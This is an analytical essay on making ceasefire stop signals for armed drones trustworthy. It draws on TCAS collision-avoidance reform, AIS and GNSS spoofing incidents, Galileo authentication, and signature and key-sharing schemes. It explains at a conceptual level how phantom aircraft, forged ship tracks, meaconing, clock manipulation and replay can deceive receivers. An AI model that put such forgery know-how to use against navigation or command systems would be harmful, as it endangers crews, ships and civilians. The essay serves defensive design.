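Japan's investigators published their report eleven days after the collision and asked the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, to state explicitly that pilots must comply with advisories. Germany's investigators asked for the same in October. ICAO changed its rules, and pilots must now follow a resolution advisory even when it contradicts a controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory. *On Perception and Reality in Wireless Air Traffic Communications Security* (2016) adds that controllers may not interfere once an advisory is in force.

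Engineers also changed the software. The version on the Japanese aircraft could not reverse its advisories in such an encounter. A newer version allowed reversals between two TCAS aircraft, but it had a weakness when the aircraft were close in altitude and both climbing or both descending because one crew was disobeying its advisory. Version 7.1, whose standard dates from 2008, no longer relies on the coordination messages alone. It detects this "vertical chase" from how the aircraft are moving and can reverse both advisories. In a case like Überlingen, it could have told the Boeing, whose crew was following its advisory, to climb and the Tupolev to keep descending.

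The same update replaced the order "adjust vertical speed, adjust", which told pilots to climb or descend more slowly, because some did so faster instead. Pilots now hear "level off, level off". Leveling off is sometimes a bigger change than the situation needs, but the FAA accepts that in exchange for an order that is hard to misread. A stand-down order would need to be equally clear, which is difficult when a drone in flight must do something other than stop.

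A conflict between orders like the one at Überlingen could arise in the strait between North and South. Suppose a valid stand-down signal arrives while an officer, unaware of it, is ordering his drones to press an attack. If North's drones put the signal first and South's put the officer first, both forces will follow their rules correctly, but only North's will stop. The states would have to set the same ranking in advance. They would also have to tell their officers as soon as the signal took effect. For the same reason, the German investigators recommended that aircraft automatically send their advisories to controllers.

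But giving the machine's order priority makes a forged order more dangerous, because the post-Überlingen rules deliberately give crews little freedom to judge an advisory false and save themselves by ignoring it.

### What if the other aircraft isn't there?

Like AIS on ships, TCAS doesn't authenticate its radio messages, so a transmitter that imitates a transponder can make an aircraft appear where there is none. *On the Feasibility of Exploiting Traffic Collision Avoidance System Vulnerabilities* (2020) describes such a "phantom aircraft" attack, built with cheap radio equipment and public information. According to its analysis, an aircraft with TCAS could, under certain conditions, be more likely to collide than one without it.

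Longo and colleagues went further in *On a Collision Course* (USENIX Security, 2024), triggering false resolution advisories on certified aircraft equipment. In January 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued an advisory on two weaknesses in TCAS II. One could let an attacker suppress resolution advisories, and operators can fix it by updating the transponder or moving to a newer collision-avoidance system. The other could let an attacker fake the presence of aircraft, and CISA listed no remedy for it. CISA judged that attackers were unlikely to exploit either weakness outside a laboratory because the attacks require very specific conditions.

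TCAS follows rules that engineers wrote by hand, whereas the newer system, ACAS X, looks up its advisories in tables that a computer has calculated beforehand to balance the risk of collision against that of needless alarms. Versions of ACAS X include ACAS Xa for airliners, which can coordinate with aircraft that still carry TCAS II; ACAS Xu for larger uncrewed aircraft, which can order turns as well as climbs and descents; and ACAS sXu for small drones. Standards bodies have published specifications for all three. The uncrewed versions are closer to the situation over the strait, since a drone can carry out an advisory without waiting for a pilot.

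False inputs can still mislead a collision-avoidance system that has better logic. *Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2020) combined the official ACAS X code with recorded flight paths and simulated wireless attacks on the aircraft. On average, the attacks moved aircraft 590 feet off their original paths. If that shift were entirely vertical, it would use up more than half of the 1,000 feet that normally separates airliners at cruising height. The simulation measured displacement, not collisions. In most cases, a crew that obeyed a false advisory would move a few hundred feet, find no other aircraft and return to its altitude, but a forged stand-down order could do far more harm.

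### Would the same method work between enemies?

Two pilots on a collision course both want to avoid a crash. Once A is descending, B's best move is to climb, and B would gain nothing by promising to climb and then descending. The coordination message only has to settle which aircraft climbs and which descends. The two commanders in the strait face a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which a commander who learns that the enemy has stopped may do better by attacking. The TCAS message is believable because a pilot who acted against it would risk his own life, while a promise to stop shooting has no such guarantee.

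The method also depends on openness. A transponder answers any interrogator in range, and TCAS gives no protection against an aircraft whose transponder is off. A drone on combat patrol that answered every query would help the enemy aim at it. The rules for choosing whether to climb or descend are also public, and regulators certify the equipment that applies them, whereas North and South keep their drones' rules secret.

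Aviation can also learn from its failures because countries share evidence after accidents. After Überlingen, German investigators read the recorders from both aircraft, and Bahrain, Russia, Switzerland and the United States took part in the inquiry. Even with that cooperation, more than seven years passed between the near miss in Japan and the standard for version 7.1. After a clash over the strait, neither side would be likely to give the other its records, so each would have to fix its half of the shared system while guessing what had happened in the other half.

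Pilots don't always obey collision-avoidance advisories, even though their own lives are at stake. The FAA found that they ignored most initial advisories to reverse an existing climb or descent, and the developers changed the software to issue fewer of them. An officer whose drones kept halting for no good reason would probably look for a way to switch off the stand-down signal.

TCAS may be a better model for preventing the first shot than for ending a battle. In peacetime, both states in the strait want to avoid an accidental collision and could gain from a published rule about which drone turns away when two patrols come too close. Such a rule would not require either side to give up an attack, and it might have kept the southern drone from drifting into range. It would not stop a state that wanted the incident. TCAS also does not show how to halt a large force at once, because each unit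 processes at most 30 nearby aircraft and coordinates with them one by one, and the two states have 2,000 drones between them.

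## What happens when anyone can fake the signals that ships and aircraft rely on?

US officials consider attacks on TCAS unlikely outside a laboratory, but ships and aircraft already receive false positions. According to the European Commission (2025), a growing number of satellite navigation users, including airline crews, experience position errors of hundreds of kilometres every day, often without realising it. A stand-down over the strait would face this problem if it applied only inside a certain zone or after a certain hour. A drone with the wrong position or time could then break the ceasefire while following its orders exactly.

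### Why the signals are easy to forge

International rules require AIS on ships above 300 gross tons and on all passenger ships. An AIS position report is 168 bits long, about as much as 21 letters of text. *SeaSpoofFinder* (Winkel, Willems and colleagues, 2026) lists the report's main fields, none of which proves who sent it. The time stamp gives only the second within the minute, so it would not reveal that a report was recorded a year earlier.

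Satellite navigation has a similar weakness. A GNSS receiver calculates its position from how long signals take to arrive from several satellites. Those signals travel some 20,000 kilometres and are very faint when they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can easily overpower them. The format of the civil signals is public so that any company can make receivers, but this also lets a forger imitate them. Jamming leaves the receiver with no position, while spoofing gives it a wrong one that looks normal.

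### How a false position gets onto the map

A forger can broadcast AIS messages in the name of a ship that is somewhere else or doesn't exist, and that ship will appear on the display of every vessel in range. Some crews also broadcast false AIS data about their own ships. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, 2026) found between 16 and 215 sanctioned vessels that had probably done this, depending on how strict a test was applied. A false track attracts less suspicion than switching AIS off, which would alert insurers and ports. It only has to fool distant monitors, since anyone nearby can see the ship.

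Forged AIS messages can also enter tracking data without being broadcast by radio. Ship-tracking websites collect messages from many contributors with receivers on shore, and a contributor can upload invented ones. The monitoring group Global Fishing Watch discovered this when sailing boats appeared hundreds of miles out in the Atlantic, apparently picked up by shore antennas with a range of about 60 miles. Its *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* traces the boats to a website that ran simulated races. Ships at sea noticed nothing, but the false positions spread to other services that used the same data.

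A forged satellite signal deceives the crew as well. The ship's receiver calculates a wrong position and passes it to the AIS transmitter, which broadcasts it as usual. Every ship within reach of the forger's transmitter may report a false position at the same time, even though nobody has tampered with AIS.

An attacker can also mislead a GNSS receiver by picking up genuine satellite signals and retransmitting them, a technique called meaconing. The content of the signals is authentic, but they arrive late, and the receiver depends on arrival times.

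### Warships that never left port

On 18 and 19 June 2021, tracking data showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and the Dutch frigate HNLMS Evertsen leaving Odesa, Ukraine, for the Russian naval base at Sevastopol in occupied Crimea. Euronews (2021) reported that a live webcam showed both ships still in dock at Odesa, roughly 300 kilometres from Sevastopol. Tracking data later placed a US destroyer close to Crimea when it had not left port, according to The War Zone's *U.S. Destroyer Shows Up Right Off Crimea On Vessel Tracking Sites*.

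On 23 June the Defender did sail through waters off Crimea that Russia claims. Russian forces said they had fired warning shots and dropped bombs in its path, which Britain denied. The destroyer was broadcasting its true position at the time. Global Fishing Watch points out that if the ship had not been broadcasting, a forged track could have shown it closer to the shore or making threatening manoeuvres.

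These tracks belonged to a larger set. In February 2021 nine Swedish naval vessels had appeared to be on manoeuvres in the Baltic, and the Swedish navy confirmed that the positions were false. Global Fishing Watch found a pattern in the technical details of the false position messages, searched its worldwide database for it, and found it in the tracks of nearly 100 naval vessels, almost all American or European, between August 2020 and July 2021. The analysts compared the tracks with satellite images and confirmed false positions for 15 ships from seven countries. In one case, six warships, including the aircraft carrier HMS Queen Elizabeth, were supposedly sailing together off Ireland, but a satellite image of the spot showed none of them.

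Shore stations had reported all the suspect positions, and satellites had picked up none. One station in Poland had apparently received a signal from a ship near Kiel, more than 300 miles away. This suggests that somebody inserted at least some of the tracks into the data, but Global Fishing Watch could not establish how and did not name a culprit.

Forgers can even invent a ship. In November 2026 a loaded Iranian supertanker called the Khat Shekan, or "Line Breaker", seemed to sail past the US naval blockade outside the Strait of Hormuz. The tanker probably does not exist. gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026) reports that analysts became suspicious because it had no International Maritime Organization registration number or record of earlier voyages, and several other tracking services didn't show it.

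A forged track over the strait could make one side appear to have broken the ceasefire, and the other side's commander might resume fighting without waiting for a satellite image. The webcam at Odesa exposed the false tracks because the real ships were in the harbour it filmed, but there would be no camera over open water.

### Ships displaced by the hundred

Accounts of ships appearing in the wrong place in the Black Sea go back to 2017, and Raymaker and colleagues have since measured the problem worldwide. Their software predicts each ship's next position from its speed and course. It flags a position report that is more than 5 kilometres from the prediction, implies a speed above 60 knots, or puts the ship on land. If at least 70% of a ship's reports over half an hour are flagged, the software records an episode. It then looks for places where many ships had episodes at the same time,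 because a broken transmitter or a crew faking its position would affect only one ship.

The data covered more than 367,000 vessels from late November 2024 to early February 2025 and contained 31 problem zones, at least 22 of them with strong evidence of spoofing. The Black Sea was the worst zone, with 902 affected vessels by the strict test and 2,297 by a looser one. Ships off Sevastopol, Sochi and Novorossiysk appeared to sail in near-perfect circles, sometimes for days.

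In May 2025 the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea after a spoofing incident and stayed there for more than five weeks. Five months earlier, other ships in the area had reported false positions along the same line. Off Gaza, ships seemed to jump to an airport in Jordan, in bursts that matched escalations in the fighting. Raymaker and colleagues suspect that air defences were trying to mislead drones and missiles and affected the ships by accident. If North and South defended themselves in the same way, a stand-down order would reach their drones just when the drones' position data was least reliable.

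In the Baltic, Winkel and colleagues looked for groups of ships whose reported positions jumped from one area to almost the same point. In January 2026 they found vessels near St Petersburg displaced by about 50 kilometres, and some by about 10. Poland's Institute of Telecoms recorded major disruptions along the country's northern coast on 63% of days in August, according to Parsonson's *Polish Institute Reports Continued GNSS Disruption Along Country’s North Coast* (2026). Dagens PS's *Rekordmånga GPS-störningar i Östersjön* (2026) reports that a measuring station on the Danish island of Bornholm had by then registered 30 cases of jamming or spoofing that year, compared with 16 in all of 2025 and 11 in 2024. It also quotes a cargo captain who had no proper GPS signal for a whole day in July. The Polish and Danish counts measure different things, so they don't show which country is worse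 affected.

It is often unclear who is responsible for interference. Lithuania reported in 2026 that Russia had gone from a few spoofing antennas in Kaliningrad to several dozen, with a reach of up to 450 kilometres (Channel 24, *Дроны падают, корабли теряют ориентацию*, 2026). Equipment with that reach could cover the whole strait from either shore. But when interference spread around Stockholm in November, a Danish naval officer blamed Russia, while an analyst suspected a ship with its tracker off (Katola, *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves*, 2026). After a disrupted ceasefire, North might likewise be unable to tell whether South, an ally of South or somebody else had misled its drones.

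The Gulf has had the heaviest interference. In October 2025 the Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC), which advises merchant ships there, received reports of interference with systems that used GPS, Galileo and Russia's GLONASS together (JMIC, 2025), so a receiver may gain little from using more than one satellite system. War with Iran followed in 2026. On 11 March, JMIC (2026) counted more than 600 disruptions in 24 hours, affecting several hundred vessels and other maritime assets. An expert from the research organisation Satellite Applications Catapult told a UK parliamentary hearing that by June 970 ships a day were being jammed in the Strait of Hormuz, as reported in The National's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills* (2026).

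### What Galileo can prove

Europe's Galileo satellites now send data that lets receivers check whether navigation messages are authentic. This service, called Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), began public testing on 15 November 2021 and became operational on 24 July 2025, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)*.

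Each Galileo satellite broadcasts data about its orbit and clock, which receivers need to calculate a position. With OSNMA, the satellite adds a short code computed from those data and a secret key, and broadcasts the key a little later. The receiver checks that the key belongs to Galileo's series of keys, then uses it to recompute the code. If the two codes match, the data came from Galileo and nobody has altered them. A forger can use the key once it is public, but by then the receiver should no longer accept codes made with it.

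For this to work, the receiver must already know roughly what time it is. It compares its own clock with the time in the Galileo signal and rejects the signal if the difference is too large. *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation* (2025) shows that if an attacker manipulates the receiver's clock to match an old recording of the signal, the receiver can accept the recording as current. A drone therefore can't rely on OSNMA alone to find out the time.

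Even with a correct clock, OSNMA doesn't prove where the receiver is. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so delaying a satellite's signal by 33 millionths of a second adds about 10 kilometres to the measured distance. The delayed signal still carries genuine data, so it passes the test, and the delay is far too short for the clock check to catch. If someone receives the signals from all the satellites through one antenna and retransmits them together, receivers that lock on to the copy will calculate that antenna's position instead of their own.

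The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* describes a further service, not yet in operation, that will authenticate the part of one Galileo signal that receivers use to measure distance. This will make that part harder to imitate, but a complete rebroadcast would still contain it. The Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) also reports plans to extend OSNMA to GPS data.

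Armed forces may have access to encrypted satellite signals, which are much harder to forge than civil ones. But North and South might not have them, or might not fit the receivers to cheap drones. An attacker can also record and rebroadcast even an encrypted signal without being able to read it.

### A 10-kilometre error over the strait

Suppose North and South agree on a stand-down in the middle 40 kilometres of the strait, starting at 14:00. Outside that zone, each side may still defend its own coast. Every drone receives the order and confirms it is genuine. The table shows what a southern drone would do if its position reading were wrong by 10 kilometres or its clock by five minutes.

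| Actual situation | What the drone calculates | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 km inside the zone at 14:10 | 7 km outside | Keeps attacking | It shoots at northern drones that have stopped |
| 7 km outside the zone at 14:10 | 3 km inside | Stops | It no longer defends the southern coast |
| Inside the zone at 14:02 | The time is 13:57 | Keeps attacking for three minutes | South breaks the ceasefire |
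| Inside the zone at 13:57 | The time is 14:02 | Stops early | North may still lawfully attack it for three minutes |

A digital signature on the order would not prevent any of these errors, because the order is genuine. North could exploit this by waiting for a real stand-down and then shifting the apparent positions of southern drones into the zone. The protective emblem that Hinck and colleagues proposed for hospitals has a similar weakness, since it relies on the missile's GPS position.

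A 10-kilometre error could affect any drone within 10 kilometres of either edge of the zone, including drones in half of the zone itself. The states could add a safety margin by telling their drones to stop whenever they seem to be within 10 kilometres of the zone. That would deal with the first case in the table but make the second one worse. North could then use the same 10-kilometre error to stop southern drones as far as 20 kilometres outside the zone, which is 10 kilometres from the southern coast. A margin wide enough for the 50-kilometre jumps near St Petersburg would make the zone 140 kilometres wide, which is 40 kilometres wider than the strait.

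### Which cross-checks would help?

Time is easier to protect than position. An ordinary quartz clock drifts by a second or two a day, so a drone whose clock was set before take-off could reject any satellite time that differed by minutes. A drone stored in its launcher for months would need its clock reset before launch. Authority that expires a set number of hours after launch doesn't require the correct time at all, because a timer can count those hours without any outside signal.

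Drones could check their position in the ways sailors are advised to. JMIC tells crews to compare GPS with radar distances and with the direction of visible landmarks, and the Swedish Maritime Administration recommends at least two independent ways of fixing a position. A drone over the strait is never more than 50 kilometres from a coast, and its radar or camera could compare the shoreline with a stored map. Even if the resulting position were wrong by several hundred metres, it would still expose a 10-kilometre deception. But fog can block a camera's view, and a drone that switches on its radar reveals itself to the enemy.

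Inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation, need no outside signal. They let a drone estimate how far it has travelled since its last reliable position, though the estimate gets less accurate over time. A sudden 10-kilometre jump in its reported position would be obvious, since the drone needs three minutes to fly that far. A gradual shift would be harder to catch, particularly with cheap sensors. The compass provides another check. In March 2026, the tracking service MarineTraffic identified apparent voyages through the Strait of Hormuz as false partly because the ships' reported headings didn't match their tracks, gCaptain reported.

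Drones can also check one another's positions. If two drones measure a gap of 2 kilometres between them but calculate the same position, at least one position is wrong. Raymaker's and Winkel's groups found spoofing at sea in a similar way, by comparing many ships. The drones' check would miss a deception that shifted both positions by the same amount in the same direction, and it requires a working link or sensor between the drones.

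The states would still have to decide what a drone does when its checks disagree. If it stops, the enemy can halt it by interfering with its navigation, but if it carries on, it may attack forces that have already stood down. A stand-down that covered every weapon and took effect on receipt would avoid this choice, because a drone could obey it without knowing its position or the time. However, the states would have to give up local ceasefires and agreed start times.

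## How could a weapon tell a genuine stop signal from a forged one?

A stand-down order is useless if the enemy can forge it, even if it takes effect everywhere on receipt. A drone over the strait would probably have to check the order on its own, because jamming may have cut its link to the operator. It would therefore need to carry everything required for the check, even though the enemy may shoot it down, recover it from the water and take it apart.

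### Why a shared secret key fails

If the sender and receiver share a secret key, the sender can use it to compute a short code from the message and attach that code. The receiver repeats the calculation and checks that the codes match. This works among friendly forces but not between enemies, because any key that lets North's drones check South's messages also lets North forge them, so neither government could later prove who had sent an order.

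Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, worked on a similar problem in verifying a nuclear test ban. One country would place earthquake sensors on the other's territory to detect explosions. The monitoring country needed proof that the host had not altered the readings, while the host wanted to read every message to check that the sensors weren't being used to spy. In *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, Simmons (1985) explains why a single key could not satisfy both. The host could forge readings undetectably if it had the key in advance, but if it received the key only after each message, it had to trust the monitoring country until then. With a pair of keys, the sensor could keep the one that made messages, and the host could have the one that read them from the start.

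Sharing keys is riskier when equipment can be captured. If all 1,000 northern drones carry the same key, South could recover it from a single drone that ditches off its coast and use it to stop the rest. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, describes a related problem with US nuclear weapons. Their designers could not put the same arming code in every weapon, because a technician replacing a power supply might learn it. Giving each drone its own key limits the damage, but the sender then needs a separate code for each drone. On a slow radio link that carries 100 bits a second, sending 1,000 codes of 16 bytes each would take 21 minutes.

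The hotline between Washington and Moscow used shared secrets. Under the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), each government prepared the key tapes for the messages it sent, and the embassies delivered them. Crypto Museum's *Washington-Moscow Hotline* adds that the Soviets had insisted on producing their own keys. The cipher machines came from STK, a Norwegian firm that passed for neutral although it was a subsidiary of the American company ITT. The operators used each random tape only once, so no amount of computing could break the cipher. But both ends had to hold copies of the same tape, which worked because couriers had only a few guarded rooms to supply, whereas nobody can guard a key aboard a drone in enemy airspace.

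With digital signatures, the drone doesn't need to hold a secret key. The command post signs orders with a private key that never leaves it, and the drone checks them with a public key. South couldn't forge orders with a public key extracted from a wreck. The public key must still be protected from replacement, because a saboteur who swapped in his own could sign orders that the drone would accept.

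### Building the message

A complete stop order can fit into 40 bytes, about the length of a short sentence, plus the signature. Here is one possible layout:

| Field | Bytes | Example | What the drone checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | 4 | North and South together | Which stored public keys apply |
| Scope | 4 | All armed drones: stop attacking and fly home | Whether the order covers its type |
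| Zone | 16 | Everywhere | Whether it is inside the zone, if there is one |
| Start | 4 | On receipt | Whether the order has taken effect |
| Expiry | 4 | 20:00 today | Whether it is too late to accept the order |
| Counter | 8 | 42 | Whether this number is higher than the last one it accepted |
| Signature | 64 | A string of 512 bits | Whether the issuers signed exactly these fields |

With signatures, one key can sign an order for any batch of weapons, because the order's scope field names the batch. Earlier nuclear controls needed more machinery to do this. Anderson recounts that American doctrine changed in the 1960s and 1970s so that the president had to be able to arm selected batches of nuclear weapons, such as all the nuclear artillery in Germany. Engineers then had to turn one command into many separate codes.

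The expiry here is a deadline for accepting the stop order. The ceasefire lasts until the weapon receives a signed order to resume fighting. Since a forged order to resume could restart the war, no weapon should obey such an order unless its own government has signed it.

The signature has to cover every field, or an enemy could keep a genuine signature and change the zone. Anderson gives a toy example in which a commander sends a number. An even number means "Attack Russia", an odd number means "Attack China", and the number is authentic if it leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 337. An enemy who guesses blindly has one chance in 337. But once he has seen the number 12, he can add 337 to get 349, which has the right remainder but is odd, so the order becomes "Attack China".

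The counter and the expiry date protect against replay. Suppose a northern drone obeys order 42 and stores that number. A month later the fighting has resumed, and South plays a recording of the order. The signature is still valid, but the drone rejects the message because 42 is not higher than the number it stored. Another northern drone was in its launcher during the first ceasefire and never received order 42, so its stored number is still 41. The recording passes its counter check, but the drone rejects it because the order has expired. Only a drone that missed the original order and also has a badly wrong clock would obey the recording, and ground crews can prevent that by loading the latest counter before launch.

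Repeating an order before it expires does no harm and helps reach drones that missed it. But the counter needs a limit, because someone with a stolen key could send an order with the highest possible number, and the drone would then reject every genuine one. Software that rejects any order whose number jumps ahead by more than, say, 1,000 would block this trick.

### Who should sign?

Each government could sign stop signals only for its own forces, which would amount to two separate recall systems with a common format. At the other extreme, either government's signature could stop both forces, so each force would obey a signal signed only by its enemy. The governments could also require both signatures, or add a neutral party and require any two of the three.

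| Arrangement | One key is stolen | One government refuses | One command post is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each side signs for its own forces | The thief can stop one force | Only the other force stops | Its own force gets no order |
| Either enemy signs alone | The thief can stop both forces | The other government can still stop both | The other government can still stop both |
| Both sign jointly | The thief needs a second signature | Neither force stops | Neither force stops, unless a backup can sign |
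| Any two of three sign | The thief needs a second signature | The other two can still stop both | The other two can still stop both |

The most likely forger is one of the two governments, which already holds a key. Suppose that each keyholder has a 10% chance of being out of reach when the shooting starts, and that South has a 1% chance of stealing any key it doesn't hold. If both governments must sign, a genuine stop order gets through 81% of the time, and South can forge one only by stealing North's key. If any two of three keyholders can sign, a genuine order gets through 97% of the time, but South's chance of forging one rises to about 2% because it can steal either of the other two keys. If either government can sign alone, a genuine order gets through 99% of the time, but South can forge one without stealing a key.

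These figures assume that the failures are independent, which they often aren't. One flaw in the signing software could expose all three keys at once. People who share a task also rely on each other, as Anderson illustrates with an accident from 2007. In theory, if five people each miss an error one time in ten, all five miss it once in 100,000. The US Air Force had several such checks, but the staff skipped one after another, and a plane carried six live nuclear missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana by mistake.

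Joint signing has a precedent in arms control. *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (Simmons, 1988) describes a sensor whose data pass through a separate authentication channel for each party. Each party needs to trust only the part it contributed. An undetectable forgery would require all the parties to collude, and an outside arbiter can check the result. Simmons called this a complete technical solution after nearly two decades of work. However, his sensor reported facts that both parties had agreed in advance to collect. A stop order needs a new decision from both governments while they are fighting, and one of them may be unable to respond.

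Each government could reduce that last risk by splitting its signing key among several officers. Two mathematicians, Blakley and Shamir, independently found a way to do this in 1979. In a simple version, the key is the point where a slanted line crosses an axis, and each officer holds a different point on the line. Any two officers can draw the line and find the key, but one officer alone learns nothing, because lines in every direction pass through his point. Military systems typically require two officers out of a group large enough that at least two survive. Later threshold signature schemes let such a group sign without assembling the key in one place. North and South could also use one for their joint signature, which would be no longer than an ordinary signature, but they would have to exchange several messages to make it.

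### Keys in wartime

North and South would have to exchange public keys long before a crisis. The keys don't have to be secret, but each side must be sure it has the right one, so diplomats could hand them over in person and officials could read them back over a hotline.

A government that regrets a stop order might claim that a defector leaked its key. The test-ban sensor was designed to rule out this excuse. It generated its keys internally after both sides had sealed it, so no official ever had them. A command post could use a similar sealed device to sign its orders. If North built the device, South might suspect hidden functions. Anderson describes a remedy in which one side builds several devices and the other dismantles a sample. If North builds ten devices and rigs one, and South opens nine at random, the rigged device has a one in ten chance of escaping inspection.

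Staff at a command post must be able to destroy the private key before the enemy arrives, which is hard. The US military fitted airborne command posts with a control device that blew itself up if threatened. In tests, chip fragments a millimetre across survived the blast, so programmers split each key in two and stored the halves more than a millimetre apart. The Arms Control Association's *The New Synergy Between Arms Control and Nuclear Command and Control* suggests that, instead of storing launch codes, a chip could generate them when needed from tiny irregularities in its structure that nobody can copy. A signing key could be generated the same way.

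In a war that lasts for years, somebody will probably steal or lose a key. Each government could keep a master key in a vault and use it only to sign temporary keys for its command posts. Ground crews would load the new public keys into the drones by cable before launch. A drone already in the air may never receive notice that a key has been revoked, especially if the thief jams the signal. If temporary keys expire after 24 hours, a stolen one will stop working even if the notice never arrives.

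A drone that misses the next key will reject genuine stop orders as well as forged ones. Its authority to attack should therefore expire no later than the last key it can use to verify a stop order. North could also disable the arrangement by not loading South's new keys, and South would find out only when it tried to send an order.

### Lessons from the digital red cross

The ICRC faces many of the same questions in its plan for a digital emblem to mark protected computers. After nearly four years of consultations, it concentrated on a design called ADEM (Authentic Digital Emblem), which Felix Linker and David Basin of ETH Zurich published in 2023. A hospital using ADEM signs a statement that identifies its systems, and a government or another authority signs an endorsement of the hospital's key. An attacker who finds the emblem checks both signatures and decides which authorities to believe.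 If a government endorses a fake emblem, its signature is evidence that it did so.

ADEM has no central authority. Samit D'Cunha and Vignati, a legal and a technical adviser at the ICRC, want each competent authority to decide when and where to display the emblem, as with the painted red cross. Hinck and colleagues preferred a central body for their battlefield emblem. Few parties would sign a stand-down order, so each drone could store their public keys and would not need a central authority to identify them.

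A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, began work on digital emblems in July 2025. *Digital Emblems* (Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues, 2026) is a draft of the group's requirements, and three of its points apply to a drone under jamming. The system must not assume that a device checking an emblem has internet access. It must handle stolen keys, either by revoking them or by using short-lived credentials. The draft also warns that somebody could replay an emblem after its owner has removed it.

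The draft also requires that attackers be able to check an emblem without the target noticing, because they would not use the system if a query revealed a coming attack. *Oblivious Digital Tokens* (2025), research prompted by the ICRC project, includes a prototype and formal security proofs. A broadcast stop order avoids the problem of revealing queries, since a drone can receive and check the order without sending anything.

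None of this is ready for use. IETF's *Digital Emblems (diem) Internet Drafts* requires the group to finish its requirements, a general architecture and a technical protocol in that order. The group had planned a last round of comments on the requirements for November 2025 but was still revising them in July 2026. By then they were the only document it had adopted, and IETF's *Digital Emblems (diem)* listed the ADEM specification only as a related draft. The emblem also has no place in humanitarian law yet. It marks computers that have an internet name, so it offers a way of managing trust between enemies rather than a message for weapons.

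### Eight seconds or three minutes

Longer signatures take longer to send, and radio links that resist jamming are often slow. The table shows how long a stop order would take at 100 bits a second.

| Proof attached to the 40-byte order | Total bytes | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| One Ed25519 signature (64 bytes) | 104 | 8.3 |
| Two separate Ed25519 signatures | 168 | 13.4 |
| One ML-DSA-44 signature (2,420 bytes) | 2,460 | 196.8 |
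| Two separate ML-DSA-44 signatures | 4,880 | 390.4 |

Ed25519 is a compact and widely used signature scheme. A large enough quantum computer could calculate its private keys from the public ones, though nobody is known to have built one. The US standards agency NIST approved ML-DSA in 2024 to resist that attack. A drone flying at 200 kilometres an hour covers about 460 metres while it receives an order with one Ed25519 signature, and about 11 kilometres if the order instead has one signature from ML-DSA-44, the smallest version of ML-DSA.

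Noise widens the gap, because a single wrong bit makes a signature invalid. If the radio garbles one bit in 10,000 at random, the shorter message arrives intact 92% of the time and the longer one only 14%. Error-correcting codes can fix this damage, but they make both messages longer.

If the proof that a message is genuine is shortened too far, an enemy can guess it. Simmons describes a system that recognises a genuine message by 16 expected bits, so a random guess succeeds on average once in 65,536 attempts. An enemy sending random 64-bit messages at 100 bits a second could expect the system to accept one in about 12 hours.

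North and South could instead use the long ML-DSA signatures on the ground and the short Ed25519 signatures in the air. Before launch, the drone would receive the day's Ed25519 public keys by cable, signed with ML-DSA, which would eliminate the three-minute delay. An enemy with a quantum computer would then have one day to break each key. The drone's software should also allow the states to replace either scheme. Simmons built one of his 1984 demonstrations on a new signature method, and another mathematician broke the method within a week of the talk.

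The order can be even shorter if its meaning never varies. Each government picks a random 32-byte secret for every day of the year and puts it through a one-way function, a calculation that is easy to do and impractical to reverse. The drones store the results. To stop everything, both governments broadcast that day's secrets, and each drone repeats the calculation and checks the answers against its stored results. The two secrets together take 5.1 seconds to send, and no known quantum method would make them practical to guess. A year's results for both governments fill about 23 kilobytes. However, a secret can mean only "everybody stop now", and anyone who records it can replay it until midnight. The parts are standard, but no weapon is known to use them this way.

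### Releasing the key late

TESLA (Timed Efficient Stream Loss-tolerant Authentication), which Adrian Perrig and colleagues published in 2000, lets a sender authenticate broadcasts with short codes instead of signatures. Galileo's authentication service uses a version of TESLA and releases each secret key only after broadcasting the code made with it.

The sender picks a random key, puts it through a one-way function to get a second key, puts that through to get a third, and so on, then uses the keys in reverse order. Anyone who has one key can calculate all those used before it, but none used after it. Each drone takes off with the first key to be used.

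Suppose each key is used for ten seconds, and the key for the ten seconds after 14:00:00 is made public at 14:00:20. A drone receives an order with its code at 14:00:05 and stores both. When the key arrives, the drone repeatedly applies the one-way function to it until the result matches the key stored before takeoff. This proves the key is genuine, and the drone can then use it to check the code. If jamming blocks the key, the drone can calculate it from any later one.

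This method depends on each drone having an accurate clock. At 14:00:25 the key is public, so South can use it to forge an order. A northern drone with a correct clock rejects the forgery because it arrived after the key's release. A drone whose clock is 15 seconds slow accepts it, because its clock reads 14:00:10, which is before the key's release.

The delay before the key is released must therefore exceed the worst clock error in the force. After three months in a launcher, a drone's quartz clock could be three minutes out. A delay long enough to protect that drone would take as much time as an ML-DSA signature. With 16-byte codes and keys, a TESLA order takes only 5.8 seconds of radio time, but the drone in this example could not trust it until after 14:00:20. An Ed25519 signature would have let the drone trust the order in eight seconds. TESLA makes more sense for messages that a headquarters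 sends all day, such as renewals of expiring authority.

Once a key is public, anyone can make a matching code, so a recorded code, unlike a signature, can't show an investigator who sent the order.

### A genuine signature can hide another message

Simmons also discovered that a valid signature can carry secret information. In his simplest example, the sender has two secret keys, and messages made with either one pass a check with the public key. An accomplice who knows both keys can tell which one the sender used, and so learns one hidden bit. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) traces the idea to an American plan of 1978 for counting Minuteman missiles. The United States would scatter its missiles (100 of them, in Anderson's account) among 1,000 silos, and a Soviet device in each silo would report, under a Soviet signature, whether a missile was there. Ten hidden bits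 would have been enough to identify a silo and show the Soviet Union where to aim.

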